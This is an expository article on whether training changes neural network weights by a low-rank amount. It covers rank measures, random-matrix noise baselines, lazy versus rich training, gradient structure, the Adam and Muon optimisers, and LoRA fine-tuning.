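# Low-rank changes to neural network weights during training: lazy networks, linear recurrent networks and LoRA fine-tuning

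## What does it mean for training to change weights by a low-rank amount?

A neural network's weights are adjustable numbers arranged in rectangular tables, or matrices. Training starts from some initial weights and adjusts them in small steps, each meant to lower the network's error on a batch of examples. Subtracting the initial weights from the final ones gives the total change. Several groups of researchers have done this for quite different networks. They report that although training could change every entry independently, a few patterns, each spread across the whole matrix, account for most of the change or most of its effect on what the network computes. This property is called low rank.

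The claim that training changes weights by a low-rank amount matters in practice because low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of adapting a large language model to new data, permits only low-rank changes. This restriction reduces the memory and computation LoRA needs. Researchers dispute the claim, in good part because they mean different things by "low rank". Almost no real weight change is low-rank in the strict sense, and the several looser definitions can give ranks as far apart as 475 and 5 for the same matrix.

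### A weight matrix and its change

One layer of a network turns a list x of n numbers into a list of m numbers. It multiplies x by an m×n weight matrix W, adds a constant to each result, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The entry of W in row i and column j sets how strongly input j affects output i. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) trained an image classifier with three hidden layers of 512 units each. Each matrix between consecutive hidden layers is 512×512, so it has 262,144 entries.

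Write W0 for the matrix before the training in question and W for the matrix after it. Then

W = W0 + ΔW,

where ΔW is the weight change. There is no hypothesis in this equation, since any two matrices of the same shape have a difference. It does split the layer's work in a useful way. For any input, Wx = W0x + ΔWx, so the trained layer computes what the starting layer would have computed from that input, plus a correction. The hypothesis enters with a claim about the form of ΔW.

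### Outer products and singular values

The simplest low-rank matrix is an outer product, written uvᵀ, of a column u of m numbers and a column v of n numbers. The entry in row i, column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v. With u = (1, 2, 3) and v = (4, 5), the rows are (4, 5), (8, 10) and (12, 15), all multiples of v. Multiplying an input x by this matrix gives (uvᵀ)x = u(vᵀx), which is u scaled by vᵀx, a single number that measures how strongly x points along v. If training changes a layer's weights by uvᵀ, it therefore adds a multiple of u to the layer's output, before any nonlinearity, and has no effect on inputs perpendicular to v.

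The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. A 512×512 matrix can have any rank from 0 to 512. An m×n matrix of rank r can be written as the product of an m×r matrix and an r×n matrix. LoRA uses this factorization, so it adjusts only mr + rn numbers per matrix, while full fine-tuning adjusts mn (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*). For a 4096×4096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

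A matrix is a sum of outer products in many different ways. The singular value decomposition is the one in which the pieces do not overlap. Every matrix A has the form

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here the u's are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, as are the v's, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ … are never negative. As *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) explains, the matrix sends the direction vₖ to the direction uₖ and stretches it by a factor of σₖ. Strict rank counts the directions for which σₖ is above zero, however small it is.

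For example, the 2×2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. It is the sum of a strong piece with 1.5 in every position and a weak piece with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The squared entries of the matrix add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, and the squared singular values add up to 9 + 1 = 10. These two totals are equal for every matrix, and the total is usually called the energy. The strong piece here holds 9/10, or 90%, of the energy.

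Keeping the first k pieces of the decomposition and dropping the rest gives the closest matrix of rank k to the original. Rudelson and Vershynin (2008), in *Sampling from large matrices*, note that this holds whether the error is measured by its energy or by its worst-case stretching, which equals the first singular value left out, σₖ₊₁.

### Softer measures of rank

Strict rank is nearly useless on real weights. Adding random noise in the tenth decimal place to each entry of a 512×512 matrix of rank one raises its rank to 512, although the matrix has barely changed. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, points out that fine-tuning updates all have full rank in the strict sense. Any claim that a real change is "low-rank" therefore relies on a less strict measure.

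Five such measures can be computed from the singular values alone. Here pᵢ = σᵢ²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) is the share of the energy in direction i, and qᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …) is direction i's share of the sum of the singular values.

| Measure | Formula | Value for the 2×2 matrix above |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01σ₁ | 2 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 1 |
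| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | 1.75 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σ pᵢ² | 1.22 |
| Stable rank | (Σ σᵢ²)/σ₁² = 1/p₁ | 1.11 |

The cut-offs in the first two rows are conventions. *Behemoth* (2026), a study of editing facts in language models, uses 95% of the change where others use 90%, and the choice can change the measured rank a good deal when the singular values fall off slowly. The other three measures have no cut-off. Entropy effective rank lies between 1 and the strict rank, and equals the strict rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Stable rank has the same bounds and varies continuously with the matrix, so Tropp (2015), in *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, calls it more suitable for numerical work than the algebraic rank.

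Papers use the same names for different measures of rank. Rudelson and Vershynin first called stable rank "numerical rank", and *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) lists "effective rank" as another name for it. Other papers use "numerical rank" for the number of singular values above a threshold and "effective rank" for the entropy measure, so readers need the formula to interpret an "effective rank of 40".

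Three of the five measures belong to a single family, the Rényi ranks, which Altaf uses to explain why they can conflict. The Rényi rank of order α is (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)). At α = 0 it counts the nonzero singular values, and the threshold count is a version of this with a cut-off. At α = 2 it is the participation ratio, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the stable rank. Higher orders emphasise the strongest directions more. For any matrix, the value never increases with α, so the stable rank can't exceed the participation ratio. All five measures ignore the overall size of ΔW, so multiplying it by a thousand changes none of them.

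Functional rank, unlike an energy rank, depends on what the network does. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, keep W0 fixed, replace ΔW by its best rank-R approximation, and run the network on its task. The functional rank is the smallest R at which the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, falls below 5% of its initial value. It can be far smaller than an energy rank, since most of the energy in ΔW may not matter for the task. It also takes more work to measure, and a different task or a stricter tolerance would give a different number for the same matrix.

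### The noise baseline

Whether a stable rank of 60 is low depends on the stable rank of a matrix with no structure, which we can calculate using random matrix theory.

Fill a matrix with independent random numbers of mean zero and equal variance. Its singular values are not all alike, but neither do they scatter without limit. For a large matrix they fill a definite band, with a definite density, and the name for that density is the Marchenko–Pastur law. Let n be the longer side and m the shorter, let c = m/n, and let each entry have variance 1/n. In the form that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, give, the density at x is

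√(4c − (x² − 1 − c)²) / (πcx), for x between 1 − √c and 1 + √c,

and zero elsewhere. For a square matrix c = 1, and the formula shrinks to √(4 − x²)/π between 0 and 2, which is a quarter of an ellipse. There is a wide spread of values, many of them small, and a hard upper edge. The largest singular value of pure noise sits right at that edge, as Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, note. Anything clearly above the edge is an outlier, and the values within the band form the random bulk.

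The baseline for stable rank follows in two steps. If each entry has variance s², the expected energy of an m×n matrix is mns². The upper edge of the band is s(√m + √n), so the strongest direction has energy s²(√m + √n)². Divide one by the other, and the stable rank of noise is

mn/(√m + √n)².

For a square noise matrix of width n, the formula gives a stable rank of n/4. For a 128×896 noise matrix it gives about 67, or 0.527 of the maximum rank of 128. Altaf tested the formula on differences between two random initialisations of one model, which contain no learning. The measured fractions were 0.535 and 0.536 for 128×896 matrices, and 0.251 and 0.252 for 896×896 matrices, where the prediction is 0.250. A stable rank of 60 is therefore close to the noise value for a 128×896 matrix, but only about a quarter of it for an 896×896 matrix.

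Falling below the baseline is weak evidence on its own, because random entries are the least structured comparison available. Altaf found that even the difference between two unrelated trained models falls well below the baseline. A matrix below the baseline is therefore not just noise, but the comparison doesn't show what its structure is for.

### One matrix, five answers

An example shows how much the measures can differ. A 512×512 random matrix with total energy 1 has entries of variance 1/512² and singular values from 0 to 2/√512, or about 0.088. Adding a single outer product with singular value 0.5, in directions unrelated to the random matrix, adds 0.25 to the energy and brings the total to about 1.25.

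Noise pushes the planted singular value slightly above 0.5. For a square matrix, the result of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi implies that a planted singular value θ appears at θ + e²/θ, where e is half the noise edge. Here e² = 1/512, so the largest singular value is 0.5 + 0.004 = 0.504. The other 511 stay inside the noise band, and integrating the Marchenko–Pastur density gives the remaining figures.

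| Measure | Noise alone | Noise plus one direction | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 506 | 475 | 6% |
| Entropy effective rank | 412 | 397 | 4% |
| 90% energy rank | 261 | 242 | 7% |
| Participation ratio | 256 | 23 | 91% |
| Stable rank | 128 | 4.9 | 96% |

By the threshold count the matrix is at 93% of full rank. By stable rank it has about five directions. Both calculations are right.

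The threshold count fell only because the threshold, one per cent of the largest singular value, rose from 0.0009 to 0.005. That put 31 of the smallest noise values below it. The count carries almost no information about the planted piece. The energy rank is high because the planted direction holds only 20% of the energy, so the other 70 points needed to reach 90% have to come from noise directions. The strongest of those holds about 0.6%, so it takes about 241 of them. Stable rank is the total energy divided by the square of the top singular value, which here is 1.25/0.504² ≈ 4.9.

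The calculation planted one direction, but none of the five measures equals 1. Stable rank does not distinguish this matrix from a very different one made of exactly five equal pieces, which also has a stable rank of 5. Counting outliers does give 1, since exactly one singular value lies above the noise edge of 0.088. The matrix's top singular vector is also close to the planted direction, with a squared overlap of about 0.992 by the formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, where 1 would be a perfect match.

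The 512×512 matrix in the example can be read in two ways, and both appear in the literature. It could be a weight change ΔW with one strong direction and a long tail. Altaf describes real fine-tuning updates as having a few strong directions on top of such a tail, though the tail there need not be noise. Or it could be the whole trained matrix W, with the noise as a random W0 and the planted piece as an exactly rank-one ΔW. In that case every measure gives 1 for ΔW but the figures in the table for W, so the result depends greatly on which matrix a study measured.

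If the planted singular value is less than half the noise edge, here 0.044, the largest singular value of the sum stays at the edge and no outlier appears. A weight change that is exactly rank one can therefore be too small to make the spectrum of W look different from that of a random matrix.

### Lazy and rich training

How far weights move during training is a separate matter from how many directions they move in, and researchers distinguish two regimes.

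In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. Let w be the list of all the weights in the network, w₀ their starting values and f(x; w) the output for input x. The approximation is

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f(x; w₀) lists how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each weight at the start. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though still as nonlinear in x as the network was. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when gradient descent on the real network and on this approximation follow nearly the same path until training stops. They obtain this by multiplying the output by a large factor α, with the starting output at zero. The weights then need to move only about 1/α as far to fit the same targets.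 The error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the movement, so in the scaled output it is about α × (1/α)² = 1/α, which fades as α grows. Very wide networks behave this way under the standard scaling of the initial weights, without anyone choosing an α. Training then amounts to regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains. Each weight barely changes, and the many small changes still add up to a large change in the output.

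In the rich regime, the internal representations change substantially during training. Researchers disagree about what counts as learning features, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) requires at least that the hidden activations for a given input change from their starting values. One way to achieve this is to make the output smaller at the start, for instance by scaling the final layer by one over the width instead of one over its square root, so that the weights have to move further. Simon and colleagues illustrate the rich and lazy regimes with a network of 200 hidden units that learns to imitate one with three. The 200 units grow and gather around the directions of the three when the output is multiplied by 0.1, but hardly move when it is multiplied by 30, although the loss still falls. Networks can also train in regimes between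 these two, and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that intermediate regimes can generalise best, depending on the task. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks did worse when trained in the lazy regime, and they doubt that lazy training explains the success of deep learning.

Neither regime's definition specifies the rank of the weight change. Weights can move far along one direction or a tiny distance along hundreds. Laziness is relative to a starting point, which need not be random. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to their linear approximation around the pretrained weights during fine-tuning.

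### Three bodies of evidence

Three literatures that developed largely separately support the case for low-rank changes. Thamm and colleagues used random matrix theory to study image classifiers, including some they deliberately trained to be lazy. They concluded that the trained weight matrices consist of a random bulk left from initialization plus a low-rank contribution. Schuessler and colleagues studied recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, on tasks borrowed from neuroscience. They found that the weight changes had low functional rank even though nothing in the training required it, and they derived the reason in a simplified linear network. The third literature concerns language models and LoRA.

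In LoRA, the engineer constrains the weight change to be low-rank. LoRA's success shows that a low-rank change can be enough for a task, but not that unconstrained training would produce one. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained a language model further on code without this constraint and found that the weight change was not low-rank, as measured by the 90% energy rank.

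"Initialisation" also means different things in these literatures. For the image classifiers and the recurrent networks, W0 is random, so the Marchenko–Pastur law describes its spectrum and an outlier in the final matrix W is a fair sign of something learned. For fine-tuning, W0 is the pretrained matrix, which already has strong directions, so an outlier in the final W may predate fine-tuning. To identify what fine-tuning added, we have to subtract the pretrained matrix from W.

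## Why do gradient steps change weights in only a few directions?

Training builds the weight change ΔW out of many small updates, so ΔW can have a few dominant directions only if the updates largely share them. Each training example contributes a matrix of rank one, but this alone doesn't explain the few directions, because with realistic batch sizes there are soon enough examples for their sum to reach full rank in any weight matrix. An explanation also has to show why the contributions of different examples are similar, and how long they stay similar.

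### One outer product per example

Take one layer with weight matrix W, and let x be the list of activations that reach it from the layer below. The layer computes h = Wx, and the rest of the network turns h into an output and a loss L. Raising the entry Wᵢⱼ by a tiny amount raises hᵢ by xⱼ times that amount and changes no other part of h. Therefore

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂hᵢ) · xⱼ.

Let δ be the list of the numbers ∂L/∂hᵢ. It measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each unit's input, and backpropagation computes it by carrying the error back from the output. The gradient for one example is then the outer product δxᵀ, a backward error vector times a forward activation vector. For a batch of B examples the loss is an average, and so is the gradient:

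G = (δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δ_Bx_Bᵀ)/B.

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a small multiple of G at each step, so after T steps ΔW is a weighted sum of BT outer products. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) write trained weights as random starting weights plus BT "spikes". A language model applies the same matrix to every token (a word or a piece of one), so each token in the batch adds its own outer product, as each time step does in a recurrent network.

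The rank of ΔW therefore can't exceed BT, but this bound grows too quickly to be of much use. With batches of 32 examples and a layer of width 512, it reaches full rank after 16 steps, about 1% of the way through the first pass over 50,000 training images. In a language model, it may reach full rank in a single step. Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, trained a 12-layer model of width 768 on 0.80 billion tokens in 1,530 steps. Each step summed about 520,000 outer products, for matrices whose rank can't exceed 768.

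### What lines the outer products up

A sum of half a million outer products can still have low rank if either the backward vectors or the forward vectors span only a few directions.

The backward vectors δ can span only a few directions when the network has few outputs and everything above the layer is linear. In that case the K outputs are Jh, where h is the layer's output and J is a fixed matrix with K rows. If e is the vector of errors at the outputs, then δ = Jᵀe, and the gradient over a batch of B examples is Jᵀ(e₁x₁ᵀ + … + e_Bx_Bᵀ)/B. Since Jᵀ has only K columns, this gradient has rank at most K, however large the batch. For example, in a linear network with ten outputs, each layer's gradient has rank at most ten, even over a million images.

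Real networks have nonlinear units above the layer. The slope of each unit's function depends on the example, so J differs from one example to the next. How close the gradient stays to low rank depends on how much these slopes vary.

For the simplest network, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, settled the question for the first step. Their network has N hidden units and one output, f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where wᵢ is the weight vector of unit i, aᵢ its output weight and σ the nonlinear function. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors without any structure, and the output is close to zero at the start, so the error on each example is nearly its label y. If every slope is replaced by the average slope μ₁, the first step on n examples with learning rate η becomes

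ΔW ≈ (ημ₁/n) · a(y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)ᵀ,

which has rank one. Every hidden unit moves along the same input direction, the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels, by an amount proportional to its own output weight. What the average leaves out is a matrix of slope deviations that vary from unit to unit and example to example. These spread over many directions and reinforce none of them. Ba and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the largest singular value of this remainder is at most a constant times log²n/√n of the gradient's own.

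Structure in the data adds a direction to the gradient. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, studied inputs with an uneven bulk plus one direction q along which they vary much more, with a standard deviation of n^ν. Every forward vector contains a multiple of q, so the outer products share that direction whatever the labels are. The gradient is approximately the sum of two rank-one terms, one along q and one from the bulk of the data, weighted by the residuals (how far the predictions miss).

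If the bulk is not too uneven, the exponent ν determines which terms matter. When ν is below 1/4, the gradient is close to rank one and usually follows the residual-weighted bulk, unless the residuals align with the spike in the data. Between 1/4 and 1/2, the gradient has rank two. At 1/2 and above, the data spike dominates and the gradient can again be nearly rank one. With the 750 examples used in the simulations, the two boundaries correspond to inputs that are about 5 and 27 times as spread out along the spike as along the strongest direction in the bulk. A nearly rank-one update can therefore mostly reflect the direction in which the network's inputs vary most.

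The activation function matters too. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a slope that jumps between 0 and 1, so the slopes differ greatly between examples. Sonthalia and colleagues found that the residual term is smaller with ReLU than with similar smooth functions.

These results concern a single step. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, studied a whole training run of a two-layer network with K outputs and a fixed output layer. When the starting weights W0 are small, every unit's input is near zero, where a smooth activation function has almost the same slope for every example, so the gradient is approximately rank K. They proved that later updates lie mostly in a 2K-dimensional subspace that W0 and the first gradient determine. K of its dimensions are that gradient's main input directions, and the other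 K are the inputs that W0 maps to the gradient's main output directions.

They then used the block to build a smaller network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, a four-layer network confined to 20 dimensions chosen using the block had 40,400 parameters instead of 1.85 million, and it matched the full network's test loss and accuracy almost exactly. Finding those dimensions took only one forward and one backward pass. The choice of dimensions matters, because the same small network confined to 20 random dimensions got stuck at a much worse solution. For an image network in which they trained only the final layers, accuracy fell 5 to 10% short, though doubling the dimension closed much of the gap.

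### When a signal shows above the noise

A rank-one update is easy to see in ΔW, but in the trained matrix W the random starting weights can hide it. The half-edge rule from the previous section covers square matrices only. For a d×N matrix of random entries with variance 1/d, the noise edge is 1 + √c, where c = N/d. An added rank-one matrix of strength θ, in directions unrelated to the noise, produces an outlier if and only if

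θ > c^(1/4),

and the outlier then sits at √((1 + θ²)(c + θ²))/θ. Mathematicians call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who established it in 2005.

The square of the outlier's position is θ² + 1 + c + c/θ². This is smallest at θ = c^(1/4), where it equals (1 + √c)², the squared edge of the noise band. The threshold is therefore at θ = c^(1/4), where the outlier merges with the noise band. Below the threshold, the top singular vector carries no information about the planted direction.

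Ba and colleagues worked out θ for the first training step. If the target function has overall size F and its linear part has size ℓ, then

θ = ημ₁√(ℓ² + F²d/n).

The ℓ² term under the root is signal. The other term, F²d/n, comes from chance correlations between inputs and labels in a finite sample, and shrinks as the number of examples n grows. For a square matrix and a purely linear target with ℓ = F = 1, as many examples as input dimensions, and ημ₁ = 1, θ is 1.41 and the outlier is 2.12, just above the edge at 2. The squared overlap between the outlier's direction and the true direction is 0.25.

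With the linear part removed (ℓ = 0) and ημ₁ raised to 1.5, the outlier appears at 2.17, more clearly than before, yet its direction consists entirely of chance correlations in the sample. So even after one step, an outlier shows only that the updates shared a direction, which may be unrelated to the target.

The learning rate η also affects how well the learned features perform. When η is of ordinary size, the update can be as strong as W0 along its one direction, but its total energy is negligible compared with that of W0. Ba and colleagues proved that the hidden layer's features are then better than random ones but can't beat the best linear model. When η grows like √N, the update's energy is comparable to that of W0, and the network beats the best linear model for some targets.

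### Many steps: outliers that come and go

The simple formula no longer applies after the first step because it assumes that the planted direction is independent of the noise. From the second step on, the activations and errors that make up each update depend on the random weights they pass through. Lauditi and colleagues extended the theory to cover this dependence for very wide networks. They define the BBP time as the training step at which the first outlier leaves the bulk. In principle, BT spikes could produce BT outliers, but the spikes mostly share a small subspace. In image classifiers with 256 to 2,048 channels, trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, a few singular values left the bulk over thousands of steps, while the bulk stayed in place.

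The bulk did not stay fixed in their language models. These models have about 50,000 possible outputs, one for each token in the vocabulary, and widths of at most 1,536. The limit of K on the gradient's rank is therefore larger than the width of the matrix, so it does not restrict the rank.

A signal that repeats from step to step grows faster than the noise, at least for a while. Suppose, as a simplification, that each step adds the same rank-one piece of strength s plus a square matrix of fresh, independent noise with edge e. After T steps, the rank-one piece has strength Ts, while the noise has edge only √T·e. By the half-edge rule, the signal emerges once Ts > √T·e/2, or after (e/(2s))² steps. If the signal in each step is a tenth of the noise edge, this takes 25 steps. The signal would take longer to emerge if the starting weights also contained noise.

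This advantage lasts only while the signal keeps contributing gradients in the same direction. Once the network has fitted the signal, those contributions stop, while whatever else training is fitting keeps growing. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) works this out exactly for a linear model. The target is a rank-one "teacher" matrix θvvᵀ plus random noise in the labels, and the inputs have strong directions of size 1 and weak directions of size λ. By time t, training has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−t) of what there is to learn along a strong direction, but only 1 − e^(−λ²t) along a weak one. With λ = 0.1, the weak directions take about a hundred times as long.

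The label noise does not stay small in those directions. To explain noise in the labels with an input that is ten times weaker, the model needs weights that are ten times larger. The signal emerges early from the strong directions, and later the weak ones bury it under fitted noise. Depending on its strength, the signal can do one of three things:

- A weak signal never produces an outlier.
- A strong one produces an outlier that stays.
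- An intermediate one produces an outlier that leaves the bulk and later sinks back into it.

Coeurdoux and colleagues proved only part of this three-way division and state it as a conjecture, but simulations support it. The outlier's overlap with v peaks inside the window, which gives a precise meaning to "early stopping", ending training before the training loss has stopped falling. The weakest signal that ever becomes visible has θ = 1.69 when there are as many examples as input dimensions, and θ of about 41 when there are a hundredth as many.

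The teacher's contribution to the weights keeps growing towards θvvᵀ even as the outlier sinks back into the rest of the spectrum. The absence of an outlier is therefore weak evidence that a direction is absent from the weights.

The presence of an outlier can also mislead, because it may not align with the teacher. When Coeurdoux and colleagues trained a two-layer nonlinear network on the same task, outliers aligned with the teacher rose and fell together in both layers. In a one-layer attention model, the value matrix, which determines what the model reads, behaved the same way. The key matrix, which helps determine where the model attends, also developed outliers, but they were orthogonal to the teacher.

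### What pulls towards high rank

Fitted noise works against low rank. In the linear model, the learned change is a rank-one signal plus full-rank noise, and the noise grows relative to the signal over time. Rotation of the gradient also works against low rank. Two rank-one updates in different directions add up to rank two, so if the gradient's main directions rotate during training, ΔW collects all the directions they pass through. Xu and colleagues found that the directions do rotate, but that the gradient shrinks as the network fits its data, so the later steps add little. The gradient need not shrink this way when a network trains on a stream of fresh text. In the language models of Goyal and Ramkumar, the entropy effective rank of the gradient rose towards the end of training under every optimiser, because lowering the learning rate shrank the leading singular values and left the bulk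 unchanged.

Weight decay adds a full-rank term to the weight change that does not depend on the gradient. In the usual form, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ now stands for the decay strength, before adding the update. After T steps, the starting matrix W0 has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^T · W0, so ΔW contains −(1 − (1 − ηλ)^T) · W0. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, that term is −0.63 W0. If W0 is random, this term is full-rank even if every gradient has rank one.

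Weight decay can also lower the effective rank of the trained matrix itself. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, replaced the usual rule with one that subtracts about the same amount from every singular value, which shrinks the small ones by the largest proportion. In a language model with 257 million parameters, this cut the mean entropy effective rank of the weights by a factor of 2.17 but raised validation loss by 1.10%.

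### Adam and Muon

The derivations so far assume plain gradient descent. Most large models are trained with AdamW, which combines weight decay with the Adam optimiser. Adam keeps a running average of each entry of the gradient and divides it by the typical size of that entry, so that all weights change at a similar rate. On the first step, this reduces to taking the sign of each entry.

Taking the signs of a rank-one gradient uvᵀ leaves it exactly rank one, because the signs of uvᵀ are the signs of u times the signs of v. A rank-two gradient, however, can become full rank. For example, the 512×512 gradient whose entry in row i and column j is i − j + 0.5 has rank two, but its sign matrix, with +1 on and below the diagonal and −1 above it, has rank 512. Adam can therefore add many weak directions, but the strong ones still dominate. In this example, the two strongest directions of the sign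 matrix hold 81% of its energy, the 90% energy rank rises only from 2 to 4, and the stable rank rises from about 2.0 to about 2.5.

The same concentration appears in language models. *Spectral Allocation* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly different optimisers move the weights along the singular directions of the momentum, the running average of gradients from which they build their updates. One direction held most of the momentum's energy. SGD moves the weights along each direction in proportion to its singular value, so nearly the whole update lies along that direction. Adam amplified the weak directions about tenfold relative to SGD, but the top direction still dominated.

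Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, removes the imbalance between singular values. If the momentum matrix has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon updates the weights by a multiple of UVᵀ, which keeps the same directions but sets every singular value to one. In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications instead of computing the decomposition. Each update of a 512×512 matrix then has rank close to 512 by every measure in the previous section, even when a few directions dominate the gradient.

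Amplifying directions with so little energy could help or hurt, depending on whether they hold signal or noise. Goyal and Ramkumar tested this by equalising only part of the momentum's spectrum and leaving the rest unchanged. The gradients were already far from rank one, but their entropy effective rank stayed below about 280 for most of training, compared with about 620 for square noise of the same width. The table shows the final validation loss of several variants (lower is better).

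| Update rule | Share of the momentum's energy equalised | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all directions equalised | 100% | 3.280 |
| All but the strongest few equalised | about 13% | 3.309 |
| AdamW with a gradual start | none | 3.396 |
| Strongest 28% of directions equalised | 96% | 3.425 |
| Momentum only rescaled as a whole | none | 3.591 |
| Strongest 1% of directions equalised | 32% | 3.875 |

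Equalising 13% of the energy came within 0.03 of full Muon, while equalising 96% of it did worse than AdamW. The rescaled run is an imperfect baseline because a numerical fault produced oversized steps on some matrices. The weak directions of the gradient therefore held much of what the model could usefully learn, but plain gradient descent hardly moves along them.

Wu and colleagues reached a similar view by estimating, for each singular direction of the momentum, the step size that would most reduce the loss on held-out text. This step was small for the strongest direction and several times larger for most of the others. An optimiser that amplifies the weak directions more than Muon does needed 13.3% to 24.0% fewer tokens to reach Muon's final loss. In language-model pretraining, then, the few directions that dominate the gradient's energy are not the ones where larger steps would help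 most.

Nearly all the available measurements of rank after training are of the whole matrix W, not of ΔW. In Goyal and Ramkumar's models, however, the output matrices of each block started at zero, so W equals ΔW for those matrices. Under AdamW, the effective rank of the attention output matrices rose throughout the run and was still rising when training stopped. A single Muon step produces a full-rank update. The variants that equalised only the strongest directions never gained much rank in these matrices. AdamW's slow increase is to be expected, because its updates are still dominated by the gradient's few strong directions.

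Xu and colleagues also measured the weight change itself in small classifiers. With Adam or Muon, most of the change stayed inside the predicted block, though the share was smaller than with SGD.

The full weight matrix W also ends training with a flatter spectrum under Muon than under Adam, both in the transformers of *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) and at most layers of the networks for three-dimensional shapes in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026). *Muonᵖ* (2026) tests a version of Muon that leaves the weak directions weaker, and the effective rank of the weights drops much faster during training. These networks start from random weights, which have high rank. A high final rank under Muon could therefore come from a high-rank change or from initial weights that training left mostly intact, and the spectrum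 of W alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Higher rank is not always better. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) argues that gradient descent has a bias towards simple solutions and that Muon and Adam both lose it. In one of its tests, transformers trained with SGD extended a rule to a case left out of training, but transformers trained with Muon did not. In Goyal and Ramkumar's experiments, AdamW sharply reduced the rank of the weights and still performed well, so they doubt that a flat spectrum explains Muon's faster training.

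How AdamW and Muon compare can depend on the task. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), AdamW collapsed the stable rank of a small language model's weights, while Muon preserved it and reached a lower validation loss. In an image classifier with a matched architecture and training budget, AdamW did not collapse the rank, and it beat Muon.

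## What do random-matrix tests show about networks trained in the lazy regime?

In the lazy regime, gradients hardly change direction during training, so theory can predict the weight change ΔW more fully than in other regimes. But ΔW is hard to detect after training because it is much smaller than the random starting weights W0. Thamm and colleagues trained an image classifier in the lazy regime and applied random-matrix tests to one of its weight matrices. The tests could not distinguish this matrix from a random one, even though the network classified half of the test images correctly, five times the rate of chance. Signs of learning appeared only when they subtracted W0 and tested ΔW.

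### The weight change in a linearised network

Take one layer of a network with K outputs. Write a(x) for the activations that reach the layer when the network's input is x, and bₖ(x) for the slopes of output k with respect to the layer's own results. Both normally change during training. In the linearised network they keep the values they had at W0, and only the errors change. Let rₖ(x) be the slope of the loss with respect to output k on example x. The gradient for that example is

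(r₁(x)b₁(x) + … + r_K(x)b_K(x)) a(x)ᵀ,

and adding up all the steps gives

ΔW = −Σₓ (c₁(x)b₁(x) + … + c_K(x)b_K(x)) a(x)ᵀ,

where cₖ(x) is the total of rₖ(x) over the steps that used example x, scaled by the learning rate. The data and W0 fix every vector in this formula before training starts. Training sets only the numbers cₖ(x).

If every layer above is linear, bₖ(x) is the same for all examples, and the sum collapses into K outer products:

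ΔW = −(b₁s₁ᵀ + … + b_K s_Kᵀ), with sₖ = Σₓ cₖ(x)a(x).

The whole weight change then has rank at most K, however many examples and steps the training used. In *Low-Rank Learning by Design*, Baker, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2024) proved a weaker bound for linear networks in general, which limits only the rank of a single gradient. Outside the lazy regime, the layers above also train, so the vectors bₖ change direction, and the sum of gradients from different steps can have rank above K.

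The bound is looser for ReLU networks because a ReLU unit passes the backward signal only for examples that make it active, so bₖ(x) depends on x again. Linearising the network fixes the pattern of active units for each example, but the patterns still differ between examples. The bound becomes K times the number of distinct patterns. With ten outputs, 52 patterns are enough to allow full rank in a 512×512 matrix, so the strict bound is useless for 50,000 images.

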